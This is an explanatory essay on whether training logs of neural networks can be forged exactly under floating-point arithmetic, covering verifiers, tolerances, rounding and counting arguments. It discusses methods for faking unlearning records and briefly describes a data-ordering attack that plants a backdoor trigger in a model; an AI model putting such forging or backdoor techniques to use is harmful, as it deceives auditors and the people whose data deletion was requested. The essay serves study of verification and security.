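# Is exact forging of neural network training feasible in finite-precision arithmetic?

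## What is a forged training step, and when is it exact?

Data forging falsifies the record of how a neural network was trained. The model's owner leaves the model unchanged but alters the record of which data produced it, so that a particular example, such as a photograph whose subject has asked for its deletion, seems never to have been used. The forgery succeeds if someone who repeats the recorded computation gets the recorded result, or something close enough to it. Researchers have disputed how close the match must be, and whether a perfect one is possible on real computers, since *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) described the idea.

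### How a training step works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes those numbers until the function's outputs fit the labels in a dataset, and the usual method is minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the training program draws a small random group of examples, the minibatch. For each example it computes a gradient, which is a list, with one entry per parameter, of how fast the loss (the model's error on that example) grows as that parameter grows. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

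θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/b) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θₜ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θₜ is the full list of parameters after t steps, η is the learning rate, which scales the update, and b is the number of examples in the minibatch. The term ∇ℓ(θₜ; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the gradient for the example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, and the sum runs over the minibatch. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. With 60,000 images and minibatches of 100, an epoch takes 600 steps and a run of ten epochs takes 6,000. Each image is used once per epoch, so it appears in ten of those 6,000 steps.

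Forging relies on the fact that, in this formula, the examples affect the next parameters only through their average gradient. If two minibatches have the same average gradient at θₜ, they lead to the same θₜ₊₁, and no one can tell from θₜ₊₁ which one the owner used.

A model with a single parameter w shows how this can happen. Suppose it predicts w·x and its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is (w·x − y)·x. At w = 1, the examples (x = 2, y = 1) and (x = 1, y = −1) both have gradient 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a minibatch of one, either example takes w from 1 to 0.8. Real networks have thousands or billions of parameters, and the match has to hold in every one of them.

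### The training log and how a verifier checks it

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) originally designed the training log to let the party that trained a model show that it had done the work, for instance in an ownership dispute with someone who stole the model. The log contains the parameters at regular intervals (checkpoints), the indices of the examples in each minibatch, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.

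A verifier who doubts part of the log loads one checkpoint, runs the listed minibatches through the update formula and compares the outcome with the next checkpoint. In the scheme of Jia and colleagues the owner may save a checkpoint only every k steps, and the verifier saves effort by testing just the largest few updates in each epoch. Research on forging mostly takes the simplest case, a checkpoint after every step. The verifier then accepts a step if

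‖θₜ₊₁ − θ′ₜ₊₁‖₂ ≤ ε

where θₜ₊₁ is the logged checkpoint and θ′ₜ₊₁ the verifier's own recomputation of it. The double bars stand for the l2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance: square the difference in each parameter, add up the squares and take the root. The number ε is the tolerance.

The verifier starts each check from a logged checkpoint, so a small error at one step does not carry over into the check of the next, and a forger only needs each altered step to pass on its own. As Thudi and colleagues point out, passing the check shows only that the listed minibatch could plausibly have produced the checkpoint, and several different minibatches might be plausible in that sense.

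### Why an owner would swap minibatches

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes a right to be forgotten, and the most rigorous way to honor it in a trained model is to retrain from scratch without the person's data. Retraining a large network is expensive and may produce a worse model, or simply a different one. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, note that even a minor change to the data can lead the training of a deep network to a different end point, especially when the deleted data make up a whole class or cluster. An owner who forges the training log keeps the old model and avoids the expense. Forgery would also help an owner who wants to deny having trained on a copyrighted work.

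The owner can also cheat far more easily than the thief Jia and colleagues considered, who has only the final parameters and would have to invent an entire plausible training history. The owner has the true log and needs to change only the entries that mention the unwanted example, leaving all the checkpoints untouched. Thudi and colleagues call this substitution a forging map, which sends each pair of checkpoint and minibatch to the same checkpoint with another minibatch.

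However, the owner has to change every such entry. In the run of 6,000 steps above, the deleted image appears ten times. If the owner misses one appearance, the log still lists the image, and if one substitute fails the verifier's check, the verifier detects the fraud. The owner also cannot count on reusing the same substitute throughout, because gradients depend on the current parameters. In the one-parameter model, the two examples had equal gradients at w = 1, but a step later, at w = 0.8, their gradients are 1.2 and 1.8, so the owner has to look for a new match.

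At any given step, though, the owner can usually leave most of the minibatch alone. If one example out of b has to go, the other b − 1 can stay, and their gradients cancel out of the comparison. What remains, before any rounding, is a forging error of

(η/b) · ‖g − g̃‖₂

where g is the gradient of the deleted example and g̃ that of its replacement. A large minibatch thus shrinks the error without any skill on the forger's part. It does not bring the error to zero unless the two gradients are equal.

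Forging is exact when the substitute minibatch gives the next checkpoint with zero error, and approximate when it gives nearly the same checkpoint and the owner hopes that the error falls within the tolerance. In the one-parameter model, replacing the original example with x = 1, y = −1 is exact. Replacing it with x = 1, y = −0.9 gives a gradient of 1.9 and a new parameter of 0.81 instead of the logged 0.8, a forging error of 0.01. A verifier with ε = 0.05 would accept this substitute, but one with ε = 0.001 would reject it.

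### The forgery game

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi et al., 2024) expresses these rules as a game, a common device in computer security for specifying what an attacker may do and what counts as success. The verifier trains a model, logs every checkpoint and minibatch, picks one step at random and challenges the owner to forge it. The owner may study the whole log and the dataset, and may use any method to produce a substitute minibatch. The verifier rejects the substitute if it is the same as the original or contains an example that the task does not allow. Otherwise, the verifier uses its own hardware to compute the next checkpoint from the substitute, and the owner wins if the result is within ε of the logged checkpoint.

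Requiring the minibatch to differ in at least one example only prevents an owner from resubmitting the original. Requiring valid examples is much more restrictive. For an image classifier, a valid example has whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 and a label for exactly one class. Without this rule, an owner could treat the pixels and labels as unknowns, solve for values that give the right gradient, and submit an "image" with a pixel value of −40.7.

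The rule can make exact forgery impossible, as the one-parameter model shows. Suppose its inputs must be whole numbers from 0 to 255 and its labels must be 0 or 1. The substitute x = 1, y = −1 is then invalid. The only valid example with gradient 2 at w = 1 is the original, x = 2, y = 1, so no exact forgery of that step exists with a minibatch of one. Larger minibatches give the forger more combinations of examples to try, but those combinations must meet more conditions when the model has more parameters. Even LeNet, a small image classifier that Suliman and colleagues used in their experiments, has 61,706 parameters.

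Winning the game once is not enough to forge a deletion. The game covers a single random step, and any change to its minibatch counts, whereas an owner answering a deletion request has to remove a particular example wherever it occurs. A proof that the owner must lose the game at even one of those steps would therefore defeat the whole forgery, as long as the checkpoints stay fixed and the proof covers every substitute the owner could use.

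Exact forging requires ε = 0, the condition Baluta and colleagues used in their earlier work on forging. Zero error means that all the parameters agree to the last bit, and whether they do depends on how computers add numbers.

### Floating-point numbers and honest error

Computers represent most non-whole numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines a floating-point number as a whole number, the significand, multiplied by a power of two. The significand is limited to 24 binary digits in binary32, the standard single-precision format, and 8 in bfloat16, a shorter format designed for neural networks. Between 1 and 2, neighboring numbers are therefore about 0.00000012 apart in binary32 and about 0.008 apart in bfloat16. The gap doubles at each higher power of two.

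A number that falls between two representable values must be rounded to one of them. The decimal 0.625 is exactly 0.101 in binary, but, as Python's tutorial *Floating-Point Arithmetic* explains, most decimal fractions have no exact binary form, so the machine stores a nearby number instead. This includes the learning rate of 0.1 in the example above. Results of arithmetic need rounding too. The IEEE-754 standard, which most processors follow, requires each basic operation to return the true result rounded to a number in the format, usually the nearest. Adding the same two numbers under a given rounding rule therefore always gives the same result, but with three or more terms, the result can depend on the order of the additions.

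In a toy format with a three-bit significand, the only numbers from 8 to 16 are 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. Let a = 0.75, b = 0.75 and c = 8, all of which the format can hold.

- (a + b) + c: the first sum is 1.5, which needs no rounding. Adding 8 gives 9.5, which rounds to 10.
- a + (b + c): the first sum is 8.75, which rounds to 8. Adding 0.75 gives 8.75 again, which again rounds to 8.

The same three numbers have two different totals, so floating-point addition is not associative. The same happens in binary32 if c is 16,777,216, where the gap between neighboring floating-point numbers is also 2.

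A training step consists largely of long sums, both in matrix multiplications and in the averaging of gradients, and different machines add them up in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how a graphics processor (GPU) may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the pieces in a hardware-specific pattern, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Some chips also compute a × b + c with one rounding where others use two. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) stresses that such discrepancies arise even between devices that all follow IEEE-754. The standard governs individual operations but not their order.

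The same machine can give different results when it repeats a computation. Machine-learning software often runs quick speed trials before a computation and picks the fastest routine, which is called auto-tuning. Different routines may add numbers in different orders. When Suliman and colleagues switched auto-tuning off, recomputation on the same hardware and software gave zero error, though two different GPU models still gave different results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which studies running finished models rather than training them, similarly finds that on identical hardware the software and the shape of the input almost always fix the order of addition. The only true randomness in its experiments came from a few specialized routines that used atomic additions, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order the GPU schedules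 them.

Engineers can also make every machine add numbers in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues did this for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum, used one rounding convention for multiply-and-add, and made the sequence of training data independent of the number of machines in the cluster. Anyone can now replay a step of that training run on a consumer GPU or an Apple laptop and expect the same bits. Training ran at roughly a fifth of the speed of optimized conventional software. A model's owner has to accept this slowdown from the start, because the method cannot make a log from an ordinary run reproducible afterwards.

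In ordinary runs, a verifier who recomputes an honest owner's log on a different machine may find a small recomputation error. A verifier who requires ε = 0 may therefore reject that log, while one who allows a larger ε may let a forger pass off a forging error as rounding. Thudi and colleagues argue that forging can succeed at any tolerance above zero, given large enough minibatches. Baluta and colleagues hold that training with the same seeds, software and hardware is deterministic, so any error should count as cheating. Suliman and colleagues object that the original hardware is often unavailable, and they would judge a forging error against the error from honest recomputation.

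## Why did forging seem possible at any accuracy above zero?

The larger a random sample is, the closer its average tends to be to the population's average. Two large minibatches from the same source should therefore have similar average gradients and update a model to nearly the same parameters. Thudi and colleagues based a proof on this observation, presented it at USENIX Security in 2022, and tested the idea on a small image classifier.

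Forging built on an earlier attack. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker who controls only the choice and order of ordinary training images can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer the attacker chooses. The attacker computes the gradient that a set of doctored images would produce, then looks for ordinary images with a similar average gradient. With minibatches of 32, one trigger worked on 91% of test images, compared with nearly 100% when the model trained on doctored images directly. Shumailov and colleagues considered a precise match intractable and settled for random sampling. Rough matches were enough because the model learned the trigger over several minibatches. A forger has an easier target, the gradient of an ordinary minibatch, but every altered step has to pass the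 verifier's check.

### Why large minibatches give similar updates

Fix a checkpoint and imagine taking one training step on a single random example. The resulting parameters vary with the example. Call their mean μ, and let σ² be their total variance, meaning the variance of each parameter added up over all parameters. A step on a minibatch of b examples gives the average of b such results. Averaging independent draws leaves the mean at μ and divides the variance by b, so the minibatch's result U satisfies

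E‖U − μ‖² = σ²/b

where E denotes the expected value. Markov's inequality converts this into a probability. A quantity that is never negative can reach k times its average at most 1/k of the time, and so

P(‖U − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(bε²)

For example, if σ² = 0.0001, b = 100 and ε = 0.01, the minibatch mean has at most a 1% chance of being 0.01 or more away from μ.

If the original minibatch and a substitute both land within ε of μ, they are within 2ε of each other. Write q for the bound σ²/(bε²). The original lands close enough with probability at least 1 − q. The forger can try n independent substitutes, which all miss with probability at most qⁿ. A match within 2ε therefore exists with probability at least

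(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ)

Theorem 2 of Thudi and colleagues extends this from one step to every log that the original dataset could have produced. If there are α such logs, each with at most m steps, the theorem raises the expression above to the power mα and uses the largest σ² at any checkpoint. As b grows, q falls to zero and the probability of forging all the logs rises to 1. An owner needs to forge only the steps that used the deleted example, in the one log that exists.

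Trying more substitutes cannot make up for a small minibatch, because it improves only the factor 1 − qⁿ. The factor 1 − q accounts for the possibility that the original minibatch was unusual, and the owner fixed that minibatch's size before training began. An owner who trained with b = 100 and later receives a deletion request cannot make the theorem apply by using larger substitutes.

Theorem 3 assumes that the owner can choose any minibatch size b and draw unlimited fresh examples from the source, and that any particular example has zero probability of being drawn. Then, for every tolerance above zero and almost every dataset, the owner can enlarge the dataset to a finite size at which a second finite dataset, with no examples in common, forges it within that tolerance.

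These assumptions are generous. Suliman and colleagues point out that a real owner cannot sample indefinitely and has no access to the underlying distribution. They add that only finitely many images with discrete pixel values exist, so an owner who kept drawing images would eventually draw the deleted one again, which undermines the condition of zero probability. The theorem also applies to the enlarged dataset, which may be much larger than the one the owner used. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show what the forged examples look like.

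The same paper sketches two other routes to forging, neither of which needs large minibatches. The first uses a slightly altered copy of an example, which gives a slightly altered update if the update changes smoothly with the input. If moving the input by a distance s changes the update by at most L·s, any copy within ε/L of the original gives an update within the allowed error ε. With whole-number pixels, the smallest alteration is one gray level in one pixel, so this argument fails when ε/L is smaller than that. The second route uses a dataset that might be varied enough to contain, for almost any update, an example that reproduces it. Thudi and colleagues expect such a dataset to be difficult to build.

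### How large the minibatch has to be

A verifier accepts a match within 2ε only if its tolerance is at least 2ε. To meet a tolerance of ε, the forger must therefore substitute ε/2 for ε in the formula, which gives q = 4σ²/(bε²). When b is at most 4σ²/ε², q is at least 1 and the bound gives no information.

Thudi and colleagues give no measured value of σ², so the figures below use 0.0001 as an illustration. With a learning rate of 0.01, this corresponds to a total gradient variance of 1. The last column assumes that the deleted example appears in ten steps and that the owner has at least two substitutes to try at each step.

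| Tolerance ε | b must exceed this for any guarantee | b for about a 1% risk of failure over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 40,000 | 40 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 400 million | 400 billion |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4 trillion | 4,000 trillion |

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the theorem requires minibatches of well over 10¹² examples. MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset used in much of the forging research, has 60,000 training images, so each minibatch would be tens of millions of times the size of the whole dataset. The theorem describes what happens as the minibatch size b grows without limit, and at realistic sizes it guarantees a match only for loose tolerances.

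Markov's inequality gives a loose bound, but a tighter one would not change the result much, because the mean squared distance between the results of two independent minibatches is exactly 2σ²/b. With the same σ² and 60,000 examples in each minibatch, the results would typically still be about 0.00006 apart. Each further decimal place of agreement requires a hundred times as many examples.

Forging could still succeed. The theorem describes an owner who replaces the entire minibatch and relies on averaging. If the owner swaps only one example, the forging error is (η/b)·‖g − g̃‖, which shrinks as 1/b rather than 1/√b. If the two gradients differ by 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, reducing the error to 10⁻⁸ requires a minibatch of a million. If the gradients differ by only 0.01, a minibatch of 10,000 is enough, and MNIST could supply that.

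An owner can also search for a good substitute instead of taking the first one, but good substitutes may be extremely rare. Under mild regularity assumptions, Dixit and colleagues prove that the volume of possible inputs whose gradient is within ε of a given target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in an input and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. For linear regression, r is 2, so the exponent is 391 for inputs the size of an MNIST image (784 pixels). A tolerance ten times tighter then cuts the bound by a factor of 10³⁹¹. They find the same kind of scaling for minibatches.

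This is compatible with the theorems of Thudi and colleagues. Matches become common if the tolerance stays fixed while the batch size b grows, but vanishingly rare if b stays fixed while the tolerance shrinks. Dixit and colleagues also calculate the odds of finding a match by random sampling, and they accept that a forger may be able to construct one deliberately.

### The search on MNIST

For a training step that involved the deleted image, Thudi and colleagues drew random minibatches from the remaining data and kept the one whose update landed closest to the logged checkpoint. They tested this search on LeNet5, a version of the small LeNet classifier, trained on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01.

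In 100 trials with minibatches of 1,000, each with a random checkpoint and a random deleted image, the forging error was always around 10⁻⁶. Searching a larger pool of images helped only a little. Minibatch size mattered much more. The error fell by several orders of magnitude as minibatch size rose to 1,000, then declined more gradually. The paper is not quite consistent, since it reports an error near 10⁻⁵ for large minibatches in this second experiment. Swapping individual images in and out of the best minibatch reduced the error slightly further, but the improvement leveled off after fewer than ten swaps. When the search could use only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training set, the error was larger but still below 10⁻⁴.

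These errors are far smaller than the theorem suggests under the illustrative σ² of 0.0001. At b = 1,000, the bound gives no guarantee for any tolerance below about 0.0006, but a forger may still succeed at those tolerances.

The search also takes little compute for a single deletion. It requires one gradient step per candidate minibatch, repeated for each epoch and each deleted example. With ten epochs and 100 candidates at each step, removing one image takes 1,000 gradient steps, compared with 6,000 for a full run with minibatches of 100. Removing more than six images would therefore take more compute than retraining, although the owner would still keep the old model.

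The experiment covered a sample of individual steps in one small network, and Thudi and colleagues present it as a starting point for further study. Their figure of 10⁻⁶ leaves out hardware noise. They also did not compare their forging errors with the recomputation errors of an honest log. Suliman and colleagues later made that comparison and found that the forging errors were larger.

Thudi and colleagues caution that a forgery that passes one scheme for verifying logs may fail another, and that an auditor might reasonably be satisfied with a scheme that withstands every known attack. They foresee an arms race between better forging and better verification unless some other constraint rules forging out. They call the right tolerance an open research question whose answer probably depends on the case. Because they proved their theorem for every ε above zero, they could avoid part of that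 question.

### From nearly equal to identical

Thudi and colleagues write in their introduction that two datasets with no overlap can produce "arbitrarily similar" parameters, and add in parentheses that with finite floating-point storage this means identical parameters. If that were right, approximate forging would become exact once the error was small enough.

Two different checkpoints must differ by at least the smallest gap between neighboring floating-point numbers, so a forging error smaller than that gap would have to be zero. But the theorem limits the distance between two updates before rounding, and rounding can widen a small difference as well as remove it. In the toy format with a three-bit significand, where 8 and 10 are neighbors, 8.99 rounds to 8 and 9.01 rounds to 10, so a difference of 0.02 becomes 2. The two updates produce the same checkpoint only if they round to the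 same value in every parameter.

If a computer added up all the gradients exactly and rounded once at the end, minibatches would eventually give identical checkpoints as they grew, unless some parameter's mean lay exactly on the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. But the minibatches would have to be far larger than any real dataset, and real computers round throughout the calculation. Different minibatches produce different intermediate rounding errors, which the proof does not cover.

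The measured errors do not establish exact forging either, because they are very small but not zero. An error of 10⁻⁶ spread evenly over the 61,706 parameters of LeNet is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per parameter, roughly the gap between neighboring binary32 numbers around 0.05.

Thudi and colleagues also exclude the exact case by assumption. They conclude from Theorem 3 that nobody can use a training log to determine whether a model has unlearned an example, and that an owner can only hope to prove which algorithm they ran. The argument assumes that floating-point precision prevents the verifier from using ε = 0. This assumption about honest recomputation does not always hold, because the same hardware and software can reproduce a step exactly when auto-tuning is off. Whether a verifier can insist on such conditions is a matter of policy, but if they can, the theorem does not apply. The minibatch size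 that the theorem requires grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so no single finite size covers every positive tolerance, let alone zero.

The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the remark about storage. If rounding to finite precision reliably gave nearly equal results the same value, honest recomputations would also match exactly, and the verifier could require ε = 0.

One theorem in the paper covers zero error. Two datasets can forge each other's logs exactly if and only if training on either one can produce the same set of models. The proof does not provide a pair of different datasets that meet this condition.

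## Does rounding make exact matches easier or harder?

Rounding can make exact matches easier or harder. It can erase a small difference between two minibatches' results, but it can also give different results for two minibatches whose average gradients would be equal in exact arithmetic, because their computations accumulate different rounding errors.

Rounding can make a match fail. In the toy format with a three-bit significand, 8 and 10 are neighbors. Suppose the original minibatch has gradients 8, 0.75 and 0.75, and a substitute has 8, 1.25 and 0.25. Both add up to 9.5 in exact arithmetic. A computer that adds from left to right gets 8 for the original, because it rounds 8.75 down to 8 twice. For the substitute it rounds 9.25 up to 10, then 10.25 down to 10, so the forgery fails.

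### How large a difference can vanish

Between 0.5 and 1, neighboring numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart in binary32 (float32 or FP32 in machine-learning papers) and about 0.004 apart in bfloat16. If an owner swaps one example in a minibatch of 100 and the learning rate is 0.01, each parameter's update changes by 0.0001 times the difference between the two examples' gradients in that parameter. The largest gradient difference that rounding can hide is therefore the gap divided by 0.0001, which is about 0.0006 in binary32 and 40 in bfloat16.

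| Size of the weight | Format | Gap between neighbors | Gradient difference that can vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | binary32 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | up to 0.0006 |
| 0.5 to 1 | bfloat16 | 0.004 | up to 39 |
| 0.03 to 0.06 | binary32 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | up to 0.00004 |
| 0.03 to 0.06 | bfloat16 | 0.0002 | up to 2.4 |

These are upper limits on the differences that rounding can hide, because a smaller difference still shows up if the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the unrounded results fall at random positions, a difference of a tenth of the gap between adjacent representable numbers shows up one time in ten.

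An exact forgery also has to match every parameter at once. If the difference in each parameter is a fraction f of the gap, and the positions are independent, the chance that all N parameters match is (1 − f)ᴺ. For LeNet's 61,706 parameters, f = 0.001 gives a chance of about 10⁻²⁷. A 50% chance requires f to be about 1/89,000. With weights between 0.5 and 1, the two examples' gradients could differ by at most about 7 × 10⁻⁹ per parameter in binary32, or 0.0004 in bfloat16.

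### Updates that vanish completely

The assumption of random positions fails when the update is very small. The old weight is already a floating-point number, so if the update is less than half the gap to the next one, the result rounds back to the old weight. In bfloat16, with a learning rate of 0.01, a weight between 0.5 and 1 changes only if the minibatch's average gradient for it exceeds about 0.2 in magnitude. Any two minibatches with gradients below that threshold are certain to give the same value for that weight. In binary32 the threshold is about 0.000003.

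Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*, proved that such losses can stop training altogether. Their theorem concerns SGD on one example at a time, and assumes that a single set of parameters w* fits every example perfectly and that gradients change smoothly, at a rate of at most L. Rounding then cancels the update in every parameter once

‖w − w*‖ ≤ u/(ηL + u) · minⱼ |w*ⱼ|

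where w is the current list of parameters and u is the format's relative rounding error, about 0.004 for bfloat16. Inside that region every example leaves the model unchanged, so every example is an exact forgery of every other.

But the region is tiny, because its radius depends on the weight in w* with the smallest magnitude, and the gaps between representable numbers are small near zero. If LeNet's best weights were spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the smallest would be around 0.0000016, and with ηL = 0.1 the radius would be about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A network will lose many individual updates to rounding long before it loses all of them in the same step.

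Losing updates also harms the model. When Zamirai and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, entirely in bfloat16 with ordinary rounding, its training accuracy was 16% lower than with binary32 and its validation accuracy 7% lower. They recovered the accuracy in three ways, each of which also affects forging:

- Storing the weights in binary32 makes the gaps 65,536 times smaller.
- Kahan summation stores the part of each update that rounding removed in a second 16-bit number and adds it back later. If the log includes that number, it can reveal a swap that left the weight itself unchanged.
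- Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so small updates survive on average. *On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias* (2022) gives a proof that this helps to prevent gradient descent from stalling.

With stochastic rounding, a verifier needs the original random numbers to repeat a step. If the forger can choose these numbers afterwards, they can search over them too, but a 64-bit random seed multiplies the number of possible attempts by only 2⁶⁴.

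### Why a master copy removes most of the effect

Most low-precision training keeps a master copy of the weights in binary32. At each step the software rounds the master to a shorter format, computes the gradients with the rounded copy, and applies the update to the master.

A weight of 0.75 may be stored as a binary32 master and a rounded bfloat16 copy. Suppose one minibatch would lower the weight by 0.001 and a substitute would lower it by 0.0015. Both changes are less than half the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values, so the copy stays at 0.75 either way. The masters become 0.749 and 0.7485, which are more than 8,000 binary32 gaps apart. Repeating the original minibatch's update lowers its master to 0.748 and the copy to about 0.746.

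Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, measured this effect in reinforcement learning, where a language model trains on its own scored answers. The training software kept the master weights in binary32, and a separate program used a bfloat16 copy to generate the answers. When they trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4–0.5% of the bfloat16 weights changed at each step. In a test on 64 logic puzzles, one step raised the accuracy of a binary32 copy from 0.17 to 0.84, while the bfloat16 copy stayed at 0.19 for three steps.

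If the owner logs the bfloat16 copy, consecutive checkpoints would look almost identical, and a verifier could not replay a step from them because the update applies to the master copy. Still, 0.4% of the 1.7 billion weights change, which is nearly seven million, and an exact forgery would have to change the same ones to the same values.

The optimizer, which turns gradients into updates, may add more numbers to match. Adam, a common alternative to plain SGD, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. A verifier needs both averages to replay a step, and a substitute minibatch has to reproduce them as well as the weights.

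Recent models trained in much shorter formats still use master copies. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA describes training a 12-billion-parameter model with most of its matrix multiplications in a 4-bit format. Each number is one of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative, multiplied by a scale that it shares with 15 others. The optimizer's weights, the weight gradients and the running averages all stay in binary32. NVIDIA used the same method for the 120-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and again in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which NVIDIA believes is the largest stable training run in this format so far. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes software that saves memory by dropping the intermediate bfloat16 copy but also keeps the binary32 master.

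Researchers are also trying to remove the master copy of the weights. *ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) applied updates directly to 8-bit weights in models of up to 2.1 billion parameters, and to 4-bit weights when fine-tuning a 16-billion-parameter model. They found that simply dropping the master copy made training worse, so their method adds each step's rounding error to the optimizer's momentum, a running average of past gradients, which carries the error into later updates. Two minibatches could produce identical 8-bit weights but different momentum. A verifier who checks only the weights would miss the difference, so a log of such a run should include the momentum.

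Very short formats could also erase differences between inputs before the network computes any gradient. If an image classifier began by rounding its pixels to the eight non-negative values of the 4-bit format, 256 gray levels would become eight, and any two images that rounded to the same values would have identical gradients. This would not help an owner delete a photograph, because the substitute would be nearly the same photograph. In language models, NVIDIA's method keeps the layer that receives the text in higher precision, so this rounding would not happen there.

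### Exact collisions must exist

With unlimited precision, infinitely many checkpoints are possible, so two minibatches never have to lead to the same one. Finite precision limits the number of checkpoints. LeNet's 61,706 binary32 parameters take up 1,974,592 bits, so it has at most 2^1,974,592 possible checkpoints. If the hardware and the order of additions stay fixed, each minibatch leads from the current checkpoint to exactly one next checkpoint, so when there are more minibatches than possible checkpoints, at least two minibatches must lead to the same one.

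Suliman and colleagues count the ways to choose a minibatch of b examples from the 256ᵈ · n valid ones, where d is the number of pixels and n the number of classes. An MNIST-sized image has 784 pixels of 8 bits each, or 6,272 bits, and its label adds about three more. At b = 315, the number of minibatches falls just short of the number of checkpoints, but at b = 316 it is larger by a factor of about 2^6,236. Some minibatches of 316 valid examples must therefore produce exactly the same checkpoint, and all but about one in 2^6,236 minibatches of this size share their checkpoint with at least one other.

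Shorter formats lower the threshold. If the network stored its weights only in bfloat16, 158 images would be enough. The true thresholds are probably even lower, because a single step can reach only checkpoints near the current one. For instance, if every weight lay between 0.5 and 1 in binary32 and could move by at most 0.01 in either direction, about 180 images would be enough.

This guarantee does little for an owner who trained with minibatches of 100. Only about 2^627,000 such minibatches exist, far fewer than the number of possible checkpoints. Even at b = 316, nearly all of the minibatches in the count contain images that look like random noise, so a logged minibatch of real handwritten digits could be one of the few with no partner. Even if it has one, that partner might contain the image the owner wants to delete.

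We can prove by counting that a collision exists without learning how to find one or how hard the search would be. For example, cryptographic hash functions turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. There are more files than fingerprints, so two files with the same fingerprint must exist, yet engineers rely on the assumption that no one can find them. But cryptographers design hash functions to resist a search, whereas a network's gradients mostly change smoothly with the pixels, and a forger may be able to exploit that smoothness.

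Suliman and colleagues searched exhaustively for exact matches in very small cases. They used four-pixel images with two to six possible values per pixel, three classes, minibatches of up to five examples, and two small models. No completed search found an exact substitute for the sampled minibatch. The largest covered about 7.6 million minibatches, or roughly 2²³. Even the simpler model has 12 weights, which can take 2³⁸⁴ combinations of values in binary32, so a chance match was unlikely. The result suggests that minibatches of simple images do not often produce the same update by algebraic coincidence, but it is not evidence about minibatches so large that there are more possible minibatches than possible checkpoints.

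### Why chance is unlikely to supply a match

An owner limited to MNIST's 60,000 training images can choose from about 2^1,062 minibatches of 100, which form about 2^2,124 pairs. If each of LeNet's 61,706 parameters contributed just one independent random bit to the next checkpoint, far less than the 32 it stores, two minibatches would produce the same checkpoint with probability 2^−61,706. The expected number of matching pairs would then be about 2^−59,600.

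The estimate leaves a wide margin for parameters that are not independent. A total of 2,124 independent bits is enough to reduce the expected number of matching pairs to about one, and one parameter in 29 could supply them.

If the forger swaps only one example, the differences to hide are smaller, but there are far fewer substitutes to try. With a minibatch of 100 from a training set of 60,000 images, 59,900 substitutes remain, or about 2¹⁶. The expected number of chance matches is therefore about one if 16 independent bits must match, and about 1/18,000 if 30 must match.

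Gradients within one example depend heavily on each other. In a fully connected layer, where every input feeds every unit, the gradient for each weight is the product of one number for its input and one for its unit. LeNet's largest layer connects 400 inputs to 120 units, so 520 numbers determine the gradients of all 48,000 weights. If even a tenth of those 520 numbers each supplied one independent bit, the resulting 52 bits would be more than enough to make a chance match with any of 59,900 images unlikely.

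This is only an estimate because it treats gradients as random numbers, which they are not. The algebraic proof of unforgeability does not need that assumption because it tests the actual gradients at a given step.

### Where gradients coincide for a reason

Some parameters agree between minibatches for reasons other than chance. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If such a unit is inactive for every example in both minibatches, the weights leading into it have zero gradient and agree exactly. In a fully connected first layer, weights attached to a pixel that is black in every image also have zero gradient. The verifier can't use any of these weights to tell which minibatch the owner used.

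Low precision makes more gradient entries exactly zero. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that the share of parameters with a gradient of exactly zero had grown to 7% by the end of training. When NVIDIA trained a smaller model in both a 4-bit format and bfloat16, the 4-bit version had roughly three times as many zeros. Switching that version to bfloat16 returned the count to its usual level. The bfloat16 model had many gradients smaller than 10⁻¹², and NVIDIA suspects that the 4-bit format rounds such values to zero. Still, the other 93% of the 120-billion-parameter model, about 112 billion parameters, had non-zero gradients.

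A whole example can also contribute almost nothing, because an image's loss and gradient are small once the network classifies it correctly and confidently. Suliman and colleagues found that such examples were the easiest to forge, because the search could replace one with another whose gradient was also small. Rounding may then remove the remaining difference. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) shows in a summation experiment that, with ordinary rounding, a large enough running total stops changing when new terms are added.

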